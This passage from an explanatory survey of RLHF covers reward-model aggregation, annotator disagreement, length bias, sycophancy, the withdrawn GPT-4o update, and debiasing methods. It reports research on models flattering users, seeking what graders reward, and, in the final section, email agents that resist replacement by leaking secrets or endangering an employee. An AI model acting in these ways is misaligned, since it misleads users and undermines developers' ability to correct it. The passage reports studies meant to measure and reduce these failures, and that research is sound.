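They also prove what a reward model learns instead. With unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score, the rewards rank responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other responses:

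BC(a) = average over b of P(a preferred to b)

With two replies, this is just a majority vote. Suppose there is also a reply C that everyone likes less than B. The 60% rank the replies A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

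B now gets the highest reward, although 60% of people still prefer A to B and nobody has changed their mind. The ranking of two replies can therefore depend on which other replies the developers included.

Annotators could also exploit this by answering falsely. If the 60% said they preferred C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reward false answers, so annotators who care about the outcome may have a reason to give them.

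The Borda count depends only on the order in which each person ranks the responses, so losing 10 points counts the same as losing 1 if the order is the same. This isn't always a flaw. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

They also identify a case where pooling works. Suppose each person's benefit from a response is the average benefit plus a personal deviation, and that these deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The difference between two deviations is then as likely to be positive as negative, so the response with the higher average benefit also wins most comparisons. This assumption is plausible when annotators differ mainly in small, random ways in their tastes. It fails in the Pell Grant example, where one group has far more at stake in one response.

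Instructions to annotators can become hidden context, as in Anthropic's public preference data. Annotators chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot.

| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
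|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both halves was not given the instruction behind each choice. The researchers then trained a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response. When they compared responses by a score near the bottom of each range, the harmful answer ranked higher only 13.4% of the time, and accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%. They tested only reward models, so a chatbot trained with one might behave differently.

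### Why annotators prefer different responses

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that most disagreement between annotators is not a mistake. The paper studies two datasets with several annotators per comparison, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and counts a pair as contested if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them felt strongly. By this standard, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested.

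The researchers read samples of the contested pairs and noted possible reasons for the disagreement, often more than one per pair. They cited length most often, in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. They cited ambiguous prompts in about a fifth of each. For example, when a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response introduced itself as a database and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. They cited errors in a response, which some annotators may have missed or minded less than others, in only 14% and 24% of the samples, respectively. These reasons are the researchers' own interpretations, on which they agreed only moderately, and they did not ask the annotators to explain their choices.

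Ideally, a reward model would give two responses similar scores when annotators disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the score gap was smaller for a contested pair than for a pair on which annotators agreed. For standard Bradley–Terry models, this happened 46% of the time on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2. Guessing would give 50%, so the gap gave no useful warning of disagreement.

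They also trained models on every annotator's vote instead of the majority choice. This made the models less confident in general. For MultiPref pairs on which annotators agreed, the average probability of the higher-scoring response fell from 79% to 67%. But the models were still no better than chance at identifying contested pairs. This is consistent with the fact that a score gap of zero minimizes cross-entropy for an evenly split pair. These pairs were new, so the models had to predict from the text alone whether people would disagree, and a single score per response can't represent that a response divides people.

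Reward models that predict a range of scores did better, identifying contested pairs 62% of the time on MultiPref and up to 65% on HelpSteer2. The improvement is modest, but it might help a project decide which comparisons need more annotators.

Language models that act as judges have a similar problem. On MultiPref, one such judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs that annotators disagreed about and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed about. In WildBench, a benchmark scored by a language model, Zhang and colleagues found 21 prompts for which people would probably disagree about whether to answer or refuse. For all 21, the judge preferred the response that answered, so a chatbot that refused as its developer intended would get a lower score.

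### What counts as an error depends on the annotator's role

None of this shows whether the 40% who preferred B in the example above were wrong. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the answer depends on the role developers give their annotators, which developers rarely state.

Annotators may *extend* the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. An annotator is then wrong whenever the designers would have chosen differently, and the designers can overrule the annotator. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened prospective annotators partly by how often the applicants agreed with them.

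Annotators may instead provide *evidence* about something the designers don't already know. This could be a fact, such as whether a medicine's dosage is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a word offensive. An annotator can be right about a fact even when the designers disagree. When the question is about a community's opinion, an unusual answer may be valid evidence that it would be a mistake to discard.

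Finally, annotators may have *authority* to decide how the model behaves, like a small legislature. Their choices count because of whom they represent, so it would be an error to use a panel that does not represent the public. An annotator who disagrees with the designers or the majority is not making an error. Coyne's example is jury learning, described earlier, which lets developers choose whose views count and by how much.

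| Role | Who should annotate | How to check their work | Keep the split in the votes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' own labels | Usually not |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Compare annotators with one another | Usually not |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Do not penalise disagreement | Yes |
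| Authority | A random, representative sample | Do not penalise disagreement | Depends on what is fair |

In the example, if annotators apply the designers' judgement on their behalf, the designers can decide between A and B themselves and treat annotators who chose the other response as mistaken. If annotators provide evidence about what customers want, the 60/40 split is the finding, and the company still needs to learn how much each group stands to lose. If annotators have the authority to decide, a majority vote for A may be legitimate even though it lowers average welfare.

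Mixing these roles causes problems. Removing annotators who disagree with the designers makes sense if the annotators are there to extend the designers' judgement, but defeats the purpose if they are there to represent the public. Many instructions don't make the role clear. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they could have applied company policy, their own values or the community's standards. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by giving annotators the same comparisons with different roles.

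Coyne recommends collecting data separately for different kinds of questions. Designers could decide on a chatbot's tone, and experts could judge medical facts. Surveys could measure what people find offensive, and a representative panel could decide how the chatbot handles political controversies. This would cost more, and developers would still have to decide how much each kind of judgement counts when judgements conflict.

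### Teaching annotators to answer as the algorithm expects

Most researchers try to fit the reward model to the way people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead try to train people to choose the way the algorithm assumes.

The participants compared short clips of a delivery van in a computer game. The van loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Suppose in one clip the van makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, while in the other it makes three moves straight towards the goal but doesn't get there before the clip ends. The first clip scores −1 and the second −3, so someone who adds up the points prefers the first. But the van in the first clip now has to make three moves back, so its detour adds six moves for two coins and leaves it 4 points worse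 off in the long run. Someone who judges the quality of the driving therefore prefers the second clip. If the algorithm assumes that people add up points when they are really judging the driving, it will learn the wrong reward from their choices.

The researchers tested three ways of steering people towards one rule or the other:

- **Showing the numbers.** With about 40 people per group, participants who saw each clip's score under one of the rules followed that rule more closely. This only demonstrates that people can be steered, because real projects don't know the true scores.
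- **Training.** With 10 people per group, participants who practised a rule followed it much more closely. When they moved on to a different game, those who had learned to add up points still did so, but training in judging the driving had no clear effect there, perhaps because the method was tiring to learn.
- **Changing the question.** With nine people per group, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Both versions moved choices slightly in the intended direction, but only the change towards adding up points was statistically significant.

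In most cases, the algorithm also learned a better reward from the steered choices. One exception was the group trained to add up points. They followed the rule well, but the algorithm learned a worse reward from their choices than from those of untrained participants. In a version of the game with random events, one new question significantly shifted people towards a rule the researchers hadn't intended. The evidence is promising but far from conclusive, because the groups were small.

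One objection is that this changes what the comparison measures. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. That is convincing for the game, because the researchers taught everyone the same scoring system and could check whether the algorithm recovered it. Nobody can make that check for a chatbot, because what each annotator values isn't known. If annotators have no stable preference, training them may give them one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues themselves cite studies in which people changed their answers because they believed a machine would learn from them.

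The seriousness of the objection depends on the annotators' role. If the company wants them to extend its own judgement about good customer service, it should teach them how to judge. If it wants to find out what customers prefer, it can safely explain the task and correct factual mistakes, but it should avoid suggesting which considerations matter most. If a representative panel is supposed to decide how a chatbot discusses politics, training its members to weigh the answers in a particular way would return the decision to the developers.

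## How reward models learn wrong cues and optimisation enlarges them

Even if the company has settled its annotators' role, and their choices between draft replies are stable and well considered, the reward model must still infer from the text alone what made the chosen replies better. If annotators picked replies that solved the customer's problem, and those replies also tended to be longer, a model that rewards only length will predict many of their choices.

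This shortcut resembles those in image and text classifiers, but it does more damage. A classifier's shortcut causes errors only when the classifier happens to receive an input on which the shortcut fails. Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring responses, so it tends to find whatever the reward model overvalues.

### Longer answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023) measured how much of RLHF's apparent success came from answer length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three kinds of preference data: human comparisons of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on Stack Exchange, and automatically generated comparisons of chat replies (RLCD).

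They sorted the answers into groups of similar length and checked how much the reward rose within each group. If training had only made answers longer, the reward would not have risen within the groups.

| Preference data | Average tokens before RLHF | Average tokens after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 | 257 | 53% |
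| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% |

The 2% is a rough estimate, because few WebGPT answers written before training were as long as those written after it. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone. On WebGPT, a 156-token answer scored 1, and the score fell as answers got further from that length, so a 78-token answer scored 0.5. Language models, used in place of human judges, preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, and those from ordinary RLHF 58% of the time. On the other two datasets, the length reward did slightly better than the learned reward.

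The simulated judges may also have preferred long answers, but that would explain only part of the result. The longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty ruled out padding and repetition, so the model could lengthen its answers only by making them more descriptive.

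The researchers traced most of the problem to the reward models. The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly, but the WebGPT reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. When they balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation disappeared and accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. That model seems to have learned mostly to prefer longer answers. The Stack Exchange model kept an accuracy of 61.9% after balancing, so it had learned more than a preference for length.

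### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy has a similar history. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user objected to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

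To find out whether human preferences encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public preference data on 23 features. These included truthfulness, empathy and how well a response matched the user's beliefs. They then predicted the annotators' choices with

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σᵢ αᵢφᵢ)

where φᵢ is 1 if response A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does, and αᵢ is the weight of that feature. This simple model predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out data, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

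Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which response won, though it was not always the top one. Truthful responses were also more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so these annotators had only a mild preference for agreement. GPT-4 labelled the features and may have confused agreement with related qualities such as warmth.

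### Audits of newer reward models

Developers have known about both problems for years, and some now build their preference data to avoid them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five public reward models, including the one then at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and found that all five still had problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy.

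The test for length bias used school mathematics problems, each with three answers: a wrong one of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 and a padded correct one of about 477. The oldest reward model, based on DeBERTa, barely distinguished correct from wrong answers of similar length, but it often scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for long answers, penalised length so much that they sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

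The reward models also penalised expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average. They even scored a wrong answer higher without this phrase than with it, though an annotator who wanted honest advice would presumably have preferred the version that admitted doubt.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a user's suggested answer. The table shows how often the reward model then ranked the suggested answer first.

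| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork, built on Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, built on Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, built on Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| AllenAI, built on Llama 8B | 58% | 100% |

A perfect model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. Even the best of the five followed the user to a wrong answer on about a quarter of the questions it could answer.

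The three Skywork models have the same training recipe but different base models, so the differences between them come from the base models. The larger Qwen model was much less sycophantic than the smaller one, and somewhat less sycophantic than a Llama model of the same size. But the two Llama-based models differ even more from each other, so preference training matters at least as much as the base model.

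Reward models may also inherit preferences for particular writing styles. Fein and colleagues measured how closely a response resembled a language model's style by comparing its probability under that model with its probability under a panel of others. Across 4,800 responses, this measure had an average correlation of only about 0.1 with the reward, but the correlation for individual language models was as strong as 0.2 to 0.4, in either direction. A model's style was therefore associated with up to 16% of the variation in how the reward model ranked responses. Fein and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Malik and colleagues, who found that reward models rank text from their own base model's family slightly higher on average, although no annotator asked for this.

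Training on human choices can also strengthen a right cue and weaken a wrong one. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared an older, small reward model before and after it trained on Anthropic's 160,800 preference pairs. Before training, a harmless response scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one, other things equal. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence, a wrong cue, fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

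In 26% of pairs, the trained model still scored the response that annotators had rejected above the one they had chosen, but some of these labels may be doubtful. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with them both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with them both times. Revel and colleagues also found that rewriting responses in a more positive tone made the reward model disagree with annotators more often.

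### How optimisation enlarges a tendency

Shapira and colleagues show why a slightly wrong reward model can produce a chatbot that is much more wrong. The ideal RLHF model multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Below, s stands for 1/β, the strength of optimisation.

Suppose a user believes that muscle turns into fat without exercise. If 30% of the starting model's answers agree and 70% correct the user, and agreeing answers earn a reward of 1 while corrections earn 0, the share that agrees after training is

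0.3eˢ / (0.3eˢ + 0.7)

For the same reward gap, this gives 54% at strength 1, 76% at strength 2 and 98% at strength 5.

The theorem covers any behaviour that one can score with a number g, such as 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting. For a given prompt,

change in average g = Cov(g, e^(s·r)) / E[e^(s·r)]

where both the covariance and the average E are over the starting model's own answers. A behaviour therefore becomes more common if it is over-represented among the answers with high rewards, and rarer if it is under-represented. In the example at strength 1, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (e − 1) = 0.361 and the average is 0.3e + 0.7 = 1.516. Their ratio is 0.238, which takes the share from 30% to 54%.

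The covariance also depends on how much the starting model's answers vary. If only 1% of them agree with the user, the same reward gap raises that share to just 2.7% at strength 1 and 6.9% at strength 2. A model that consistently answers correctly produces few sycophantic answers for training to amplify.

Weak optimisation favours whichever type of answer has the higher average reward, agreeing answers or corrections, but under strong optimisation the few highest-scoring answers matter most. Suppose agreeing answers always earn 1, while nine in ten corrections earn 0 and the tenth, an unusually clear one, earns 3. Corrections earn only 0.3 on average, so at strength 0.5 agreement rises from 30% to 34%. At strength 2, however, it falls to 7%, because the trained model now mostly gives the excellent correction. The reverse can happen if a few flattering answers score far above everything else.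 A test at low strength can therefore be misleading about whether stronger optimisation will raise or lower agreement.

### Where the reward gap comes from

Optimisation can only enlarge a preference that the reward model already has. Shapira and colleagues trace the preference for agreement to comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. If annotators choose the agreeing answer in 60% of such pairs, its reward is 0.41 points higher (the log-odds, as in the earlier 60/40 vote).

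When the answers vary, the reward gap is the average of these log-odds, not the log-odds of the average win rate. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers each beat a typical correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so crude that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average reward is about 0.09 points lower than the correction's, because the tenth answer's log-odds are negative enough to outweigh the small positive log-odds of the other nine. So counting how often annotators choose agreement doesn't show whether it earns a higher average reward.

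This result assumes that data is unlimited and that preferences fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The paper proves that if the fit is only approximate, the annotators' bias still produces a reward gap as long as the bias is large compared with the error in the fit.

Even the mild preference for agreement that Sharma and colleagues found could have large effects. If agreeing with the user raises an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 56%, the reward gap is 0.24. A model that agrees 30% of the time before optimisation would then agree 35% of the time at optimisation strength 1 and 83% at strength 10.

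Annotators may favour answers that agree with the user because they find agreement kinder or more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the second cause is strongest when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, since users will tend to agree with themselves.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, identify a related problem when annotators write the prompts whose answers they judge. Medical experts tend to ask specialised questions, which produce answers full of jargon, and they tend to like jargon. A reward model trained on their choices may learn that jargon suits the question, when it only suits the person who asked. Projects could separate the effect of the question from the annotator's taste by assigning prompts at random or recording relevant facts about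 each annotator.

### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues first measured how often reward models favour agreement. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and generated 128 responses to each. Half came from a model told to support the user and half from a model told to be accurate. Three public reward models then scored the responses. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

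The next test used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This also optimises the answers, without further training. If 30% of answers agree and the reward model always scores them higher, the chance of selecting an agreeing answer is 1 − 0.7ᴺ, or 76% for four answers.

As N grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theorem predicts. The same model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning.

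These tests are better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect is. The researchers did not control for length and tone, which may also have differed between the supportive and accurate responses. The reward models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

Earlier results are consistent with this. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the preference model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They got more truthful answers with the same preference model by adding text in which the user asks for the truth, so the model could evidently distinguish truthful answers but did not always reward them.

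Sycophancy can also begin before any reward model is involved. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from five families, taken from different stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the pretrained models but present in every version with later training. That later training includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which may be enough to teach this behaviour. When the user's objection named an alternative answer, most of these models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

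### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about each user, and a new reward signal based on its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably added to the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

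A small calculation shows how mixing signals could do this. Suppose the main signal scores corrections 0.5 points above agreement, and user ratings score agreement 1 point above corrections. If ratings make up 20% of the total, corrections are still ahead by 0.2 points. At 50%, agreement is ahead by 0.25. If 30% of responses agree at the start and the optimisation strength is 4, the first mixture reduces agreement to 16% and the second raises it to 54%. Checking only whether ratings are a useful signal would miss this, because the result depends on their weight.

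The people who press those buttons also wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect the most bias in that situation. Users also can't mark down an error they don't notice, as the experiments with persuasive wrong answers showed.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. But asking what users like is a poor way to detect a model that has learned to please them. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the positive results, which it later called the wrong decision.

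Afterwards, OpenAI said it would formally approve a model's behaviour before each release and block a release over behavioural concerns even if the metrics looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some updates early.

OpenAI's account is valuable because developers rarely describe such failures in this much detail. But the company called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiments that removed one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much the user ratings contributed to the failure.

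### When a model learns what its grader wants

The process described so far makes high-scoring answers more common, and this can happen without the model representing that it is being scored. But a capable model may learn a more general strategy of inferring what the grader rewards and producing it.

Reward-seeking is hard to tell apart from a wish to help users. If a model learns that its grader prefers one style of Python code and starts using that style, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like the style too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) therefore teaches a model to believe that the grader wants one thing and that users or developers want another, by fine-tuning it on invented documents that state these claims as facts. If the model then does what the grader wants, helpfulness is no longer a good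 explanation.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run. Later versions sided more with the grader, which shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen this tendency even if nobody intends it. The run included no safety training, so the result doesn't show how the released o3 would behave.

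A model that only repeats what has scored well has to find an error in the reward by chance before exploiting it, but a model that seeks reward could exploit the error as soon as it learned about it, perhaps from a document.

### Separating causes from cues

The most obvious remedy is to correct the reward model. Fein and colleagues tried this by subtracting a single direction from the model's internal activity. For length, this direction was the difference between the average activity for long correct answers and for short correct answers. Removing it cut the correlation between length and reward in the DeBERTa model from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Similar corrections worked for doubt and for the order of answers. They did not work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement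 with right ones or caused other problems.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, propose a more ambitious method called CausalRM, which doesn't require anyone to name the wrong cue. An ordinary reward model turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, h, and computes the score from that list. CausalRM first splits h into two shorter lists. One, z_c, should contain what causes people to prefer a response, and the other, z_n, everything else. Training then does four things:

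- It computes the reward from z_c alone, using the usual loss on preference comparisons.
- It penalises the amount of information in each list, so that z_c has room only for what helps predict the choices.
- It requires the two lists together to be enough to reconstruct h, so that the model can't just discard information.
- It trains a second predictor, the adversary, to guess annotators' choices from z_n, while adjusting z_n to make the adversary fail.

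In simplified form, the main model minimises

preference loss + a · information + b · reconstruction error − c · adversary's loss

where a, b and c are weights that the engineers choose. The minus sign means that the model benefits when the adversary does badly.

On dialogue, CausalRM predicted 72.3% of held-out human preferences, compared with 70.6% for a standard reward model. On data from other sources, the figures were 62.3% and 59.7%. The gains were larger after reinforcement learning. In mathematics, a model trained with CausalRM correctly answered 74.0% of problems of familiar types, compared with 67.8% for one trained with the standard reward model. The average reward CausalRM gave also hardly changed with the length of a solution.

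To test for sycophancy, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added it at random to both kinds of response. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the standard model and 1.7 points for CausalRM. This is good evidence that CausalRM resists a misleading phrase, but it doesn't show whether the method resists favouring responses that endorse a false belief.

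It is also unclear why the method should work on a cue that annotators respond to. If length helps predict their choices, the adversary will detect it in z_n, and training will remove it from there. Since the two lists must still reconstruct h, the information about length has to go into z_c, where the reward can use it. No term in the loss penalises preferring a response for its length. The limit on information may explain some of the improvement, because it leaves less room for weak cues.

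Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, work out theoretical conditions under which such methods can succeed. If the designers can name and measure the wrong cue, then under certain assumptions a model can recover the features of a response that are independent of it. But if good answers tend to be longer, removing everything related to length also removes some of what makes them good.

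If the designers can't name the cue, they can compare annotators and keep only the preferences they share. Suppose one annotator cares about accuracy, clarity and length, and another about accuracy, clarity and politeness. The method keeps accuracy and clarity. But if both annotators also like being agreed with, it keeps agreement too. Ng and colleagues state that a wrong cue shared by every annotator cannot be distinguished from a real preference. More annotators help only if their biases differ, and someone has to use information from outside the data to decide that a shared bias is a mistake.

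### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues make that decision openly. They accept the reward model as it is, apart from one correction for prompts that contain a false belief:

corrected reward = r − λA

where A is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. They choose λ so that agreement becomes no more common than in the starting model, while the rest of the model's behaviour changes as little as possible. The paper proves that exactly one solution does this:

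λ = max(0, (1/s) · ln(M₁/M₀))

M₁ is the average of e^(s·r) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and M₀ is the same average over its corrections. In the example about muscle and fat, every agreeing answer earns 1 and every correction 0, so M₁ is eˢ, M₀ is 1 and λ is 1. Subtracting 1 from the reward for agreement removes the gap, so the share of agreeing answers stays at 30% at any strength. If the reward model already favours corrections, λ is 0 and nothing changes.

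The penalty only stops sycophancy from growing, so the 30% of users who would have received a wrong answer before RLHF still receive one. It also requires a program that can detect false beliefs and answers that endorse them, which is difficult when a user only hints at a belief or an answer avoids taking sides. The model may then learn to agree with users in ways the program misses. If developers apply the penalty to true beliefs too, the model will learn to contradict people who are right.

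Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

### Trading one bias for another

Suppose a developer applies a correction and the targeted bias disappears. The trained model may still have become worse, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters against one of the Skywork reward models that Fein and colleagues had audited, and subtracted a penalty for each token:

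corrected reward = r − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

They ran the training four times for each of three values of λ. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that it states more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
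| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The answers got shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and much less accurate. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not change.

One likely reason is that expressing doubt takes words. At λ = 8, the penalty for a nine-token phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is 0.72 points, and reward models already tend to score such phrases lower. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When a correction makes one cue earn less reward, training puts more pressure on related cues. The penalty also lowered accuracy, but the experiment does not show that overconfidence was the reason, and a 0.04 rise in stated confidence seems small next to a 15-point loss in accuracy.

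Length is also correlated with sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts, in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy, although it had no significant effect on sycophancy in the training experiment.

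Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of responses, but this can't reveal the problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four starting models that share one reward model, one correction and one set of test responses. Any score on the test responses is the same in all four cases, even if the tester knows each response's true quality. But after training, one model improves without side effects, one improves but picks up another bias, one replaces one bias with another and ends up no better or even worse, and one gets worse because the correction went too far. The outcomes differ because each trained model writes its own responses, which are not in the test set.

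An existing correction for length bias reduced the average correlation between length and reward in five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04, measured across all prompts together. But training and best-of-N selection compare answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four newer models gave higher rewards to shorter answers after the correction. In three of them, this new bias was stronger than the original one. For one reward model, the correction also lowered the accuracy of the selected answers on mathematics problems by 3.6 points.

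Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward biases and found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve showed that the trained model's answers improved but did not report whether other biases grew. The review includes the method by Fein and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the review. In a new test, that method improved the selected answers for four of the five reward models.

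They recommend that developers use the corrected reward to train, or select answers from, at least two different starting models, and then measure length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. This is practical because best-of-N selection needs no further training. However, developers will not notice if a correction worsens a bias they have not thought to measure.

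## Training on reasons, written principles and rubrics

When developers correct a reward model, they try to infer after the fact why annotators preferred one response to another. They can also write the reason down and train on it. The company with the inbox, for example, could explain that an email is urgent if a delay might hurt someone. A model that had learned this, and had learned in pretraining that warm batteries can catch fire, might flag the email that the annotators marked "not urgent".

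### Two models that like the same cheese

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether a written reason changes what a model learns from example answers. A model spec is a document stating how a developer wants its models to behave. Their method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model trains on machine-written documents that discuss its spec. These documents read like ordinary pretraining text, with no user or assistant turns.

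The simplest experiment used example answers about cheese, such as one preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone might give these answers because they like affordable things, American things, or just the taste of those cheeses. Li and colleagues wrote two specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by a liking for America. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese answers.

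The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese answers showed these values less strongly. The cheese answers alone fit several rules equally well, like the stars and moons in the toy task about shortcuts. The documents seem to have influenced which rule the model learned.

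### Agents that face replacement

Li and colleagues then tested the method on harmful behaviour. A model working as a company's email agent discovers from the messages that the company may replace it. It can prevent this, for example by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations with a single question and answer, so these tests were out of distribution. The spec gave reasons for accepting replacement, discussed how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and borrowed from Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

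The researchers compared their method with a baseline modeled on deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024. In that method, a model first answers prompts that include the relevant safety policy, reasoning about how the policy applies. Developers then remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the policy. In a second stage, the model is trained with reinforcement learning, and another model with access to the policy grades its answers. The baseline copied only the fine-tuning stage, so its results do not measure the full method's performance.

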